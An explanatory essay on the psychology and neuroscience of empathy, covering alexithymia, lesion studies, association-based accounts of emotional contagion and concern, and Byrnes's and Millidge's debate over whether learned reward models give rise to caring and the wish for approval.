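In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010) separated autism from alexithymia by recruiting 18 autistic men and 18 other men with a similar spread of alexithymia scores. Each participant brought a partner, relative or friend if he could; otherwise, a researcher he knew stepped in. The experiment was much like Tania Singer's with the couples, and again the participant couldn't see the other person's face. Some autistic people look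 less at faces, and researchers who relied on facial expressions might mistake that for a lack of empathy.

The more alexithymia a man reported, the less active his left anterior insula was when the other person was in pain. The correlation was −0.51 among the autistic men and −0.54 among the others, so alexithymia accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in activity within each group. After Bird and colleagues controlled for alexithymia, autism made no difference to activity in this region. However, they had matched the groups for alexithymia. They would still expect a weaker average response among autistic people in general, because alexithymia is more common among them.

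The men with more alexithymia had weaker brain responses, but they rated the other person's shocks as just as unpleasant. This may be because an arrow on the screen showed when a shock would be painful, so anyone could work out that he was supposed to find it unpleasant. Bird and colleagues suggest something similar. The task therefore doesn't test whether people with alexithymia are as good at judging feelings without such a cue. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes another experiment, in which people with high alexithymia saw less pain in others' faces, as the simulation account predicts. A theory-theorist could reply that someone who has trouble telling his own feelings apart may know less about feelings in general.

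Autism also gives us reason to doubt that sharing a feeling is enough to understand someone. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think or intend, yet those in Bird's experiment responded to a companion's pain as strongly as others with the same level of alexithymia. You can be upset by a friend's pain without knowing whether she wants sympathy, ice or time alone.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes one study in which alexithymia helped explain differences in affective but not cognitive empathy, and another in which an autism diagnosis predicted both kinds better than alexithymia did. Instructions may matter too. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brain responses can be relatively normal when researchers encourage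 them to share what others feel, and less so when they don't. This resembles the result in psychopathy, but autistic people are not callous in the way psychopaths are, so a lack of concern must involve more than a weak spontaneous response.

The reply about neighbouring feelings fits alexithymia most naturally. Someone who can't say whether he is sad, afraid or ashamed may still feel bad when a friend does. He could simulate her general distress and then use what he knows of her situation to work out which emotion it is. On this view, he should be able to tell whether she is upset but often be wrong about which emotion she feels.

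### Damage that separates sharing from working out

The brain has had years to adapt to all these conditions, and people who have them may differ from others in several ways at once. Injuries to particular parts of an adult brain can show more directly whether one ability depends on another. If damage in one place impairs sharing feelings but not reasoning about minds, and damage in another does the reverse, neither ability can simply be a product of the other.

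Simone Shamay-Tsoory, Judith Aharon-Peretz and Daniella Perry reported such a pattern in 2009. They compared patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, at the side of the frontal lobe, with patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle behind the forehead. Some researchers link the inferior frontal gyrus to mirroring. Each group had only around ten patients, and the study also included people with damage elsewhere and healthy volunteers. Patients with damage at the side reported less affective empathy but could still reason about what one person believes about another's beliefs. Patients with damage in the middle had trouble with this reasoning and reported taking others' perspectives less, but their affective empathy was largely intact. *Walking a fine line* cites the work as evidence that the two kinds of empathy use different parts of the brain.

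The results suggest that sharing feelings is neither necessary nor sufficient for working out what people believe. They are less clear about working out what people feel, because the patients who shared less were also worse at recognising emotions, as we would expect if mirroring helps us read expressions. The questionnaire used to measure affective empathy covered both concern and personal distress, so we can't tell from the scores whether patients who share less also care less.

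A simulation theorist could accept these findings. The midline regions help people imagine themselves in other situations, so the patients with damage there may have lost that ability, while the others may have lost some of their capacity for mirroring. If so, the injuries separated two kinds of simulation rather than simulation from theory. The patients who mirrored less could also have simulated what they could no longer mirror, perhaps by imagining the situation and noticing some general distress.

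In another lesion study, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012) tested patients with damage to the anterior insula and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*. This is compatible with Danziger's finding that people who have never felt pain can recognise it in others, because Danziger's patients had a working insula, which responded when they saw someone hurt. Recognising another person's pain may well depend on that region but not on ever having been in pain, since the region's activity is not specific to pain.

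## Can concern for others be learned by association?

Danziger's patients had never felt pain, yet the sight of an injury could still trouble them. People may have evolved to react this way, or the patients may have learned the reaction by association, because other people's distress had so often coincided with their own.

Heyes thinks the evidence suggests that we learn to feel what others feel, though many researchers assume we are born with this tendency.

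### How a cry becomes upsetting

Heyes's theory, *Learned Matching*, covers emotional contagion, which she treats as the automatic part of empathy, but not what people then think or do about the feeling they have caught. On this theory, you come to link the outward signs of a feeling, such as a sob or a wince, with the feeling itself because you have repeatedly experienced the two together. After that, the sign alone can stir the feeling. The same kind of learning links a bell with food. It requires two events that occur close together and predict each other, but the feelings don't have to match, so if other people's sobs had regularly coincided with your own pleasure, you would now enjoy hearing them.

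A baby can form some of these links alone. When she cries from hunger, she hears crying while she feels distressed, which Heyes calls *self-stimulation*. This works for sounds but not for facial expressions, because she can't see her own face. To link a wince with pain, she needs other people. Sometimes they react to an event the same way she does, as when football fans all scowl at a missed penalty (*synchronous emotion*). Sometimes an adult copies her expression, so she sees a sad face while she feels sad (*affect mirroring*).

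The result counts as mirroring, but the process that produces it is closer to prediction from cues. The baby learns to expect distress when she hears crying, much as a toddler can learn to expect a cry after a grimace. Learned Matching also suggests how Danziger's patients could have come to care about other people's injuries. They had felt no pain to link with a wince, but they had presumably been frightened or upset alongside people whose faces showed the same feelings.

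### Evidence from babies, rats and a robot

Babies get the practice that the theory requires. According to the studies Heyes collects, Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with their caregivers. The two match each other's behaviour roughly once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the adult is copying the baby. At these rates, a baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees about 300 copies of her own behaviour. Not all of these are copies of emotions, but mothers copy emotional expressions more than other facial movements, and they copy anger and sadness as well as happiness.

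It is harder to show that this practice makes babies more empathic. Heyes cites evidence that the children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and show less empathy. That fits the theory, but the lower empathy could also come from genes the children share with their mothers, or from the many other ways that life with a depressed parent differs.

The evidence from rodents is more direct. Heyes reports that rodents freeze and squeak when another animal is shocked only if they have been shocked themselves. Learned Matching explains this easily, because an animal that has never been hurt has never heard its own squeaks while in pain. However, past shocks might also make an animal more easily frightened in general. It would help to know whether rats that were shocked while unable to hear themselves still catch one another's fear.

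Carrillo and colleagues found that silencing the anterior cingulate weakened rats' reaction to another rat's shocks but not to a tone they had learned to fear. This could count against Heyes's view that contagion is ordinary association, because contagion seems to depend on a region that fear of the tone does not. Heyes answers that general learning can build a specialised mechanism. For example, people learn to read, and reading comes to rely on particular areas of the brain.

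In a 2007 project, Watanabe and colleagues built a robot baby that also learned in this way. A human caregiver copied the robot's facial expressions. The robot used a camera to classify the caregiver's expression and linked it to its own internal state at that moment. After training, it responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and internal states. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that babies use it. The robot also started with stored information about how to classify expressions, which a baby would have to learn or inherit, and its internal states may not have involved any feeling.

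### Could we be born with the match?

Frans de Waal and Stephanie Preston are the best-known defenders of the view that contagion is innate. They argue that natural selection favoured animals that became distressed when others were distressed, because such animals took better care of their young and noticed danger sooner. They can point out that contagion occurs in a wide range of species and is stronger between animals that know or resemble each other, as we would expect if it evolved for life among relatives and partners.

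Heyes replies that her theory predicts the same facts. Nearly all animals can learn by association, and most of them face threats alongside others, so contagion should be widespread. It should also be stronger between cage mates, because they have been frightened together more often. Contagion between dogs and people fits a learning account fairly well, since a dog and its owner jump at the same loud noises and are pleased to see the same visitors.

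Newborns should be a better test because they have had so little time to learn. They cry when they hear another newborn cry, and they cry less at equally loud white noise, computer-made crying or the cries of a baby chimpanzee. This looks like an inborn response to human distress, but Heyes thinks newborns cry enough in their first hours to learn that crying goes with feeling bad. She points out that they respond more to newborns' cries than to those of babies a few months old, which sound less like their own. An inborn concern for others should extend to the older babies too.

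The most telling comparison would be with a recording of the baby's own crying. A baby's own cries should upset her most if the response is learned, but not if it evolved as a response to others. One study found that newborns cried more at their own recorded cries, and another found that they cried less. Heyes discounts the second because the babies had produced those cries only 30 seconds earlier, so the sound was less novel. She may well be right, but two conflicting studies provide little evidence either way.

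Twin studies are the other main support for an innate mechanism. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy, but objects that the measures in these studies don't separate emotional contagion from understanding emotions. People might inherit an interest in others, or an ability to control their own feelings, rather than a tendency to match other people's. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that callousness is partly heritable, but that good early parenting can reduce its effects, while severe neglect in an orphanage harms the development of prosocial behaviour. Such neglect also harms language, reasoning and brain growth, so we can't tell from it what a lack of mirroring does by itself.

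Some researchers have proposed a compromise in which we inherit a tendency to learn matching responses more easily than opposite ones. Heyes has found no evidence of this and cites a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues. They paired the sight of another person's distress with either an unpleasant or a pleasant experience for the observer. Observers became more empathic when the two experiences matched and less so when they didn't. After only 16 mismatched trials, observers' faces and bodily responses showed indifference to the other person, or reactions that the researchers described as "envious" and "sadistic".

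This is striking because the participants were adults with decades of contrary experience. It shows that contagion is not fixed, but it doesn't rule out the compromise. To do that, we would need to know whether people with no relevant history learn opposite responses as quickly as matching ones, and every adult has such a history. When Heyes wrote in 2018, nobody had tested whether the anterior insula and the cingulate, the regions most involved in sharing pain, acquire their responses to other people through learning. The evidence she cites on how brain areas come to mirror others is about movement.

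### When someone else's happiness pays

Learned Matching can explain why a scream upsets you, but you may only want the scream to stop. Another kind of association could bring you closer to concern. If good things reliably happen to you when your friend is happy, you might come to like her happiness, as a child comes to like the sound of an ice-cream van.

Yi Zhang's team at the University of Southern California tested this idea in four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States (*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, 2025). As Wachtel explains in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants saw a cartoon character in everyday scenes, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. The character's happiness predicted gains for the participant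 in the congruent version and losses in the incongruent version.

When the researchers then showed participants new scenes without any rewards, those who had learned the congruent pairing reported more empathic feelings towards the character. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like, and sometimes they lost points if they chose the card it preferred. Those who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or took longer to choose the other one.

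So the pairing did affect choices that required a sacrifice, though Wachtel calls the effect subtle, and hesitating before taking the points is a small sacrifice. The difference between the congruent and incongruent groups doesn't show whether the first learned to care more or the second learned to care less. The participants were adults who presumably cared about others already, and their feelings towards a cartoon may have been mild. The study therefore shows that association can change how much people care, but not that it can produce concern in someone who had none.

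Participants' empathy carried over to situations they hadn't seen before, so Zhang's team think they attached value to the character's happiness, and not only to particular cues such as a smile. *Learning Empathy Via Pavlovian Conditioning* (Zhang and Hackel, 2023), an earlier conference summary, describes this as the process by which Pavlov's dogs learned about the bell. To learn in this way, you have to recognise that someone is happy, but it doesn't matter whether you simulate the character's delight in the dog or simply know that people like dogs.

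People may also learn empathy by watching others, without receiving a reward themselves. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports three studies in which people watched how a stranger reacted to someone else's pain. Their own empathy ratings rose or fell depending on whether the stranger was empathic, and people whose ratings rose were more willing to give up time to help. Their brain responses to the other person's pain also changed, including in a part of the anterior insula where activity tracked their ratings, which suggests that they weren't just giving the answer that seemed expected.

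### Learning to earn rewards for someone else

In these experiments, people learned to value another person's feelings. In everyday life, we also have to learn which of our actions benefit others. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), Lockwood, Apps and colleagues scanned people's brains while they learned by trial and error which choices brought rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person.

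Participants learned more slowly when earning rewards for the other person, but more empathic people learned faster. During this learning, activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area low in the front of the brain near the midline, followed the prediction error for the other person's rewards. This response was more selective in more empathic people. The simple learning rule from the ice example can therefore also describe how people learn to help.

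A small difference in the learning rate can matter. Suppose that one option always gives a reward of 1 and you start by expecting 0. After five tries, your expectation reaches 0.83 with a learning rate of 0.3, but only 0.67 with a rate of 0.2. If you learned at a rate of 0.3 for yourself and 0.2 for a friend, you would take longer to settle on the right choice for her, even if you wished her well.

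The gap between how well people learn for themselves and for others varies from person to person. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* compared 152 adults, aged either 18 to 36 or 60 to 80. The younger adults learned faster for themselves than for others. The older adults learned more slowly than the younger ones when learning for themselves, but about as well as them when learning for others. Participants who described themselves as more callous and manipulative learned more slowly for others. When the aim is to avoid painful shocks rather than to earn money, people can learn better for someone else than for themselves.

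*Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) found another difference besides slower learning. People deciding for others made less use of a mental map of the task, meaning they were less likely to apply an outcome they had seen in one situation to another where it was relevant. This difference was smaller among people who cared more about how others fared.

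These results are about how people learn to benefit others once they have a reason to. An experimenter had told participants that some rewards would go to another person, and they may have tried to earn those rewards out of kindness, politeness or a wish to do well on the task.

There is also a hint that the brain treats our own rewards and other people's alike. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a meta-analysis found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to reward prediction errors whether the reward goes to oneself or to someone else. As with pain, activity in the same region need not come from the same neurons. But if the brain did represent other people's gains and losses much as it represents our own, we might not have to learn to care about other people.

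### Does caring come free with a learned reward model?

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues for something close to this. Nobody can experience every situation to learn how rewarding it is, so the brain needs a *learned reward model*, which estimates the reward of new situations from their similarity to familiar ones. This model works from the brain's compressed description of what is going on rather than from raw sights and sounds. A good description uses general concepts, such as "a hand caught in a door", which means much the same whoever the hand belongs to. Millidge estimates that storing every concept separately for oneself and for others would take at least twice the space and experience.

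"I am hurt" and "she is hurt" therefore get similar descriptions. If the reward model gives similar values to similar descriptions, it will give her pain some of the negative value it gives yours. You would then mind her pain even if all the rewards that trained you had depended only on what happened to you. Millidge thinks that evolution didn't have to create this effect separately, but later strengthened it in some cases, such as parenting, and suppressed it in others, such as war.

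A learner that uses only two features shows how this could happen. Let *pain* be 1 if someone is in pain and 0 if not, and let *self* be 1 if the situation is your own and 0 if it is someone else's. The reward model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

value = (pain weight × pain) + (self weight × self)

Both weights start at zero. You then hurt yourself several times, and each time the reward is −1. Both features are always present, so you can't tell from experience which one causes the negative reward, and the learning rule changes both weights by the same amount. They settle at −0.5 each, which correctly values your own pain at −1. Now your friend shuts her hand in the car door. Pain is 1 and self is 0, so the value is −0.5. You mind her pain half as much as your own, although other people's pain has never given you a negative reward.

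Millidge's theory predicts that we empathise more with those who resemble us, because the brain represents their situations and ours more similarly. People do empathise more with members of their own group, and with animals more closely related to humans. But Learned Matching and theories of kin selection make much the same prediction, so this evidence doesn't favour Millidge's theory over them.

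### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning would soon remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu might feel well disposed towards feta the first time she sees it. But once she has tasted feta, her fondness for tofu will no longer affect whether she likes it. Byrnes thinks that eating tofu yourself and watching a friend eat it differ at least as much as tofu and feta do. Only eating it yourself fills you up, so he expects the reward model to learn to tell them apart too.

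In the two-feature example, the correction starts when you see other people in pain and nothing bad happens to you. The model predicts −0.5 and the reward is 0, so the prediction error is 0.5. Only the pain feature is present, so only its weight changes. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of another person's pain goes from −0.5 to −0.375, then to about −0.28, and is about −0.03 after ten such occasions. Hurting yourself again would bring back a little of the spillover, because the model would now underestimate how bad your own pain is, and correcting that error would lower the pain weight along with the self weight. But with enough experience of both kinds, the weights settle at 0 for pain and −1 for self, so you value your own pain at −1 and another person's at 0.

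| What the learner has experienced | Pain weight | Self weight | Value of another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own pain | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Its own pain, and others' pain at no cost | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Its own pain, and others' pain at an average cost of 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The example leaves out the times when the learner is not in pain. If its own pain, other people's pain and its own painless moments are equally common, two weights can't fit all three. Both settle at about −0.33, so the learner still minds other people's pain, but it also underrates its own pain and treats its painless moments as slightly unpleasant. Adding a third feature that is present only when the pain is its own would correct all three errors, with a weight of −1 for that feature and 0 for the others. So Byrnes's argument works only if the brain can represent "my pain" separately from "pain" and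 "me". That seems a safe assumption, since an animal has to tell its own injuries from others' to tend the right ones.

Byrnes accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness probably uses some of the neurons that are active when you are happy yourself. But he thinks this overlap makes you *want* Ahmed to be happy for at most a few minutes of early childhood.

Some spillover seems to last. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. Commenting on Millidge's essay, he suggests that someone who saw this every day might stop cringing, though mainly by learning to direct attention elsewhere. Millidge thinks people often do lose such reactions with experience. Heyes reports that doctors' brains respond less than other people's to the sight of someone in pain, and that the difference appears within about a tenth of a second. This could be because years of seeing pain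 without being hurt themselves have worn the spillover away, or because doctors have learned to pay less attention to signs of pain. But the nurse who goes for the ice without wincing suggests that concern can remain after the shared feeling has faded.

A reflex may also last because it takes so little effort. Suppose that a sudden movement at the edge of your vision is followed by a blow to the stomach only 2 per cent of the time. Tensing your muscles would still be worthwhile, even though you would do it for nothing 49 times out of 50, so a brain has little reason to unlearn the reflex. Giving up your evening to take a friend to hospital takes much more time and effort, so a brain that did this by mistake would have good reason to learn not to.

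### When another person's pain costs you something

The last row of the table describes a learner who does lose something when others are in pain. For example, if your friend drives you to work, her injured hand is a problem for you too. If you lose 0.3 on average when others are in pain, the value you learn for their pain settles at −0.3, and further learning won't remove it because it is correct.

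One reader of Byrnes's essay thought this could explain a good deal of empathy. Among very social animals, and especially for their young, the welfare of others often predicts one's own. Being nice to people usually leads them to be nice to you, in childhood and afterwards. The gains and losses in Zhang's experiments created the same relationship artificially.

Byrnes objects that someone who is kind because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. As a child, he didn't drive because it was illegal and dangerous for him, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. By the same reasoning, children who care about their parents because they depend on their parents' welfare should stop caring once they no longer depend on it, but they usually don't. Byrnes argues that if people were simply overgeneralising from childhood, they would also keep giving their childhood address.

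Wachtel reports that the emotional connection in Zhang's study remained strong after the rewards stopped, which seems to count against Byrnes. But a connection that outlasts the rewards in an online experiment might still fade if the character's happiness brought participants no reward for months. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to go a long time without pairing the character's happiness with rewards, or openly reverse the pairing, and then test whether participants would still give up points for the character.

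Even a lasting value of −0.3 might not be concern. The learner wants the other person's pain to end because a loss tends to follow it, and would be just as happy to prevent the loss some other way. Similarly, someone who is bothered by a friend's injury only because they need a lift would be satisfied with a taxi.

### Why might the spillover survive?

Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Against empathy-by-default*, offers a different argument for empathy by default. In this argument, other people are very hard to predict, and the efficient way to predict them is to simulate their thinking with one's own brain. This activates some of the same machinery for bodily feeling and for pursuing goals, which produces similar feelings.

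On this argument, the spillover is useful rather than a mistake, which could explain why learning doesn't remove it. Similarly, in Mafessoni and Lachmann's model, animals that completely suppressed the re-enacted response would have predicted others less well. Byrnes agrees that people simulate one another by default but disagrees that this makes them kind. Another commenter describes coming from behind to win a strategy game and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. The player simulates the dismay accurately and enjoys it, and simulating it more accurately would presumably not spoil the pleasure.

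Byrnes also thinks we can tell why a simulated situation is bad, and whether that reason applies to us. If you like the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu, you can expect to enjoy sliding it into feta, but if you pick up tofu only because it tastes good, the similar movement gives you no reason to pick up feta. Being punched is bad for you because it hurts. Someone without any social instincts might briefly think of being punched when he saw Ahmed punched, notice that nothing hurt, and carry on. If imagining Ahmed's pain did bother him, he could stop, and he would lose little by doing so if Ahmed had no power over him.

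Kaj Sotala accepts that simulation needs an addition but thinks a small one is enough. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Sotala suggests that we simulate other people in almost every social situation. For example, two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has some idea of what the other would prefer. Sotala therefore thinks the brain already has most of what kindness requires, and only has to add a component that makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want.

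This version doesn't require a matching feeling. Sotala doesn't care about dolls, but is happy to hear that a friend who collects them has a new one. Sotala only has to predict correctly that she will be pleased, and be pleased about that. Sotala also points out that people who lack an intuitive feel for others can learn to model them explicitly, and sometimes do it better. So although the hypothesis begins with simulation, it would work just as well with any accurate prediction.

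The weak point is the added component, which alone has to take an AI from understanding a goal to valuing it. A commenter on *The preference fulfillment hypothesis* observes that the same argument would make almost any goal look easy to instil. By that reasoning, an advanced AI would understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", so we would only need to add "a bit of an extra component" that made it value this. Sotala grants that evolution also gave us complicated rules for when to feel kindly towards people and when to feel envy, fear or hatred instead.

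Millidge's reply to Byrnes also relies on more than association. In the discussion below Millidge's essay, Byrnes asks why adults don't lose their empathy after seeing other people eat chocolate and getting none themselves. Millidge answers that in many cases they do. Where they don't, he suggests, the brain passes the spillover signal to further circuitry, which delivers a real reward or punishment depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. You would then be happy about a friend's good news or a rival's bad news.

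This would solve the problem of unlearning, because the reward model would no longer be making a mistake. If the circuitry delivered −0.4 whenever a friend was in pain and 0.4 whenever a rival was, a model that could tell friends from rivals would learn those values, and the initial −0.5 would have no lasting effect. But then the circuitry would determine whom you care about, rather than the spillover. The overlap between "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" could still help the circuitry detect that somebody is in pain.

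Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Byrnes's preferred explanation is that the brain can detect when a thought is a simulation of someone else's feelings, and can then withhold the error signal that would otherwise correct it, or use the information in other ways. Both therefore need a mechanism that recognises when a feeling belongs to another person and assigns it a value. Byrnes asked Millidge how such a mechanism would tell a friend from an enemy, and what it would do next. Neither Millidge's essay nor the tofu example answers these questions.

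## How could social approval produce empathy and moral feeling?

When you bring your friend the ice, her thanks may please you as much as seeing her pain ease. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought that people naturally want praise and dread blame, and that they also want to be praiseworthy, meaning that they deserve praise even if nobody gives it. You would be praiseworthy for fetching the ice even if your friend was too dazed to notice, but not if the nurse had fetched it and your friend thanked you by mistake.

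Anyone who thinks morality grows out of approval has to explain both the desire for praise and the desire to deserve it. Someone who enjoys praise could learn to do whatever earns it, but it is harder to explain why she would be ashamed of something nobody will ever discover. Smith thought we judge our own conduct the same way we judge other people's, by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it, so we can approve or disapprove of ourselves even when we are alone.

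### Why approval is a cheap teacher

A modern version of the idea treats approval as a reward and disapproval as a punishment. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that early humans passed on norms this way, perhaps before they had much language, since a grunt or a cry can express disapproval. A norm here is a standard or rule that describes how people regularly behave.

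Learning from approval is often safer and faster than learning from the results of your actions. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, but one whose mother scolds her for picking it will leave it alone next time. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still planting. Approval also brings practical benefits. Foragers who move around can carry few possessions, so a good reputation may be the most valuable thing they have.

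This explains why it would be useful to enjoy approval, but not how people come to enjoy it. The paper suggests that children could learn to. A happy parent tends to bring food, warmth and touch, while an upset one may shout. The child learns this connection, much as she learns that chocolate is good and flames are bad, and eventually values her parents' approval for its own sake.

Like other accounts based on association, this one has to explain why the lesson that approval matters lasts after people stop depending on their parents for food. Early humans needed one another's good opinion all their lives, so for them the lesson would have stayed true.

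Steven Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it makes no visible difference to their lives. He would also be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. And the wish varies a lot in strength from person to person, as hunger does, whereas a learned habit like scratching an itch with one's fingernails is nearly universal. These observations are suggestive, but the last is weak evidence because people also differ a lot in learned tastes, such as music.

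### How could a brain detect approval?

Whether the wish for approval is innate or learned, approval can't reward you unless your brain detects it. Sugar is fairly easy to detect because the tongue has receptors for it, but approval is a feeling about you in someone else's mind. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. It stings only because you understand English, politics and Rita, all of which you had to learn about. Your genes couldn't have specified which neurons would represent Rita's low opinion of you. The brain has to connect learned concepts to innate reactions, which Byrnes calls a *symbol grounding problem*.

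Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024. On his view, the cortex, the amygdala and some other regions learn about the world from scratch, while genes build the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that issue rewards. The reward circuits contain no information about Rita, so they need a signal from the learning regions that they can process.

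The process begins with crude, innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. They resemble the detector that makes you jump at a spider and may also make you jump at a centipede. They trigger a signal that you are thinking about a person. The brain also learns which other thoughts go with this signal, so a phone call about your friend can trigger it when she isn't there.

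The signal then draws your attention away from your own body. Normally, the parts of your cortex that represent feelings have to match what your body is feeling. For a fraction of a second, they don't have to, and they represent whatever feeling best fits what you are thinking about. If you are looking at your friend's crushed hand, that feeling is pain.

The reward circuits can interpret this because the brain has spent years learning which activity in the cortex goes with your own pain or pleasure. The brain applies what it has learned to your friend, but learns nothing new while doing so. Byrnes thinks this prevents the unlearning that happens in the case of tofu and feta.

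The brain also has to keep another person's feelings apart from your reaction to that person. If your boss, Zoe, is a tyrant, you may feel tense whenever she approaches, however relaxed she is. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain makes two predictions at once, one of how tense the encounter will make you and one of how tense Zoe seems.

Byrnes calls the brief reading of someone else's feeling a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is involuntary and doesn't require you to see things from Zoe's point of view. He admits that "simulation" may be too strong a word, because the thought of Zoe may just bring stress to mind through a learned association.

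Byrnes's theory combines both accounts of empathy. As in simulation, your brain uses something trained on your own feelings to respond to another person's. But you could work out what Rita thinks of you by any method, including applying general knowledge about people. You would need simulation only for her opinion to hurt. If Byrnes is right, we would need simulation to be moved by other people's feelings, but perhaps not to understand them.

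### One circuit, four rewards

In Byrnes's theory, the other person's feeling doesn't determine the reward by itself. It also matters whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and how much *physiological arousal* they cause in you (the bodily alertness that makes an encounter feel important). A simplified version is

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × how good the other person seems to feel

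Suppose your neighbour and your boss are both friends in this sense, and each seems pleased, with a score of 3. If the importance is 0.5 for your neighbour and 2 for your boss, your neighbour's pleasure is worth 1.5 to you and your boss's is worth 6. If you come to see your boss as an enemy, her pleasure is worth −6 to you, and you would rather she were miserable.

This is the kind of mechanism Byrnes asked Millidge to describe, but it is incomplete. Byrnes suggests that you come to see people as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, such as them giving you food when you are hungry. He attributes the rest to other instincts that he hasn't worked out.

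As described so far, the circuit would make you want your friends to be happy. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes you want them to like you. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. The pleasure or displeasure it detects is therefore often pleasure or displeasure *with you*.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

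| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want her to be happy | Approval Reward: you want her to be pleased with you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want him to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with him |

Byrnes's impression is that caring about others and caring about being liked often don't go together, though we might expect them to if a single circuit produces all four. He explains this by differences in what usually triggers the circuit. Someone who barely notices people across a room but responds strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, but readily notice people at a distance, so they may have fairly typical compassion and a weaker wish for admiration. He also predicts that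 thrill-seekers and extraverts, who in his view have low arousal, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, though he hasn't checked. This prediction needs testing, because otherwise his explanation could fit almost any combination of compassion and desire for approval.

The circuit is hypothetical. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the theory, is a preprint that draws on research into how the brainstem processes images, how the amygdala learns and how the brain directs attention. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the brain's ability to extend them to new situations. He is less sure about the brief simulation, and he calls the particular circuit for compassion and approval speculative and "oversimplified at best".

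The hypothalamus contains opposing groups of neurons for hunger and fullness, so a similar pair for friend and enemy is plausible. As far as Byrnes knows, though, nobody has found one. He suggests tracing the output of the brainstem's face detector to find the signal that marks thoughts about people.

### Pride without an audience

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward at its best makes us want to help people because they will be pleased with us, but at its worst it leads us to claim credit, dodge blame and flatter. It also makes us follow norms, but mainly those of people we like or admire. For instance, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Depending on whom you admire, you may learn honesty, ruthlessness or a skill such as skateboarding.

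Byrnes argues that people care about being praiseworthy even when alone because we can get a reward merely by thinking. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now, though nothing new has happened. He compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could stop the feeling by closing your eyes, even with the spider still there. It is safer for the reward circuits to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. In the same way, they respond to the thought of a friend's approval.

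Byrnes thinks pride comes from imagining other people's admiration. When you wear baggy jeans that your friends admire, you faintly imagine them seeing you, and that gives you a little of the pleasure that their actual admiration would. He wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. The number is a guess, and his evidence comes largely from introspection. When someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he wants to reread it immediately, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph. But he might just be curious about what they liked.

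The habit may affect what we think of as our true selves. Suppose you enjoy both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire walkers, you will probably see walking as what you really want and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. Byrnes thinks this happens because thinking about yourself involves thinking about how you look to others, so the desires they would admire feel most like your own.

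This gives Smith's love of praiseworthiness a possible mechanism. Your dazed friend can't thank you for the ice, but you can imagine the approval of people you admire. Yet deserving approval is different from imagining it. Suppose everyone you admire enjoys tormenting a newcomer. Smith's praiseworthy person would want to deserve praise even if that meant losing their applause, whereas Approval Reward seems to push you to join in.

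Byrnes replies that people who defy those around them usually take their norms from somewhere else, such as a historical figure, a film character or the idea that being unique is admirable. That may often be true, but if we can always suppose that a dissenter has an imaginary admirer, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

### Would a smile detector be enough?

Perhaps the brain could detect approval without simulating anyone, by finding smiles and warm voices rewarding. Byrnes accepts that something similar might explain why rats free trapped companions they feel friendly towards. If rats squeak in a certain way when they are happy, other rats may just like the sound.

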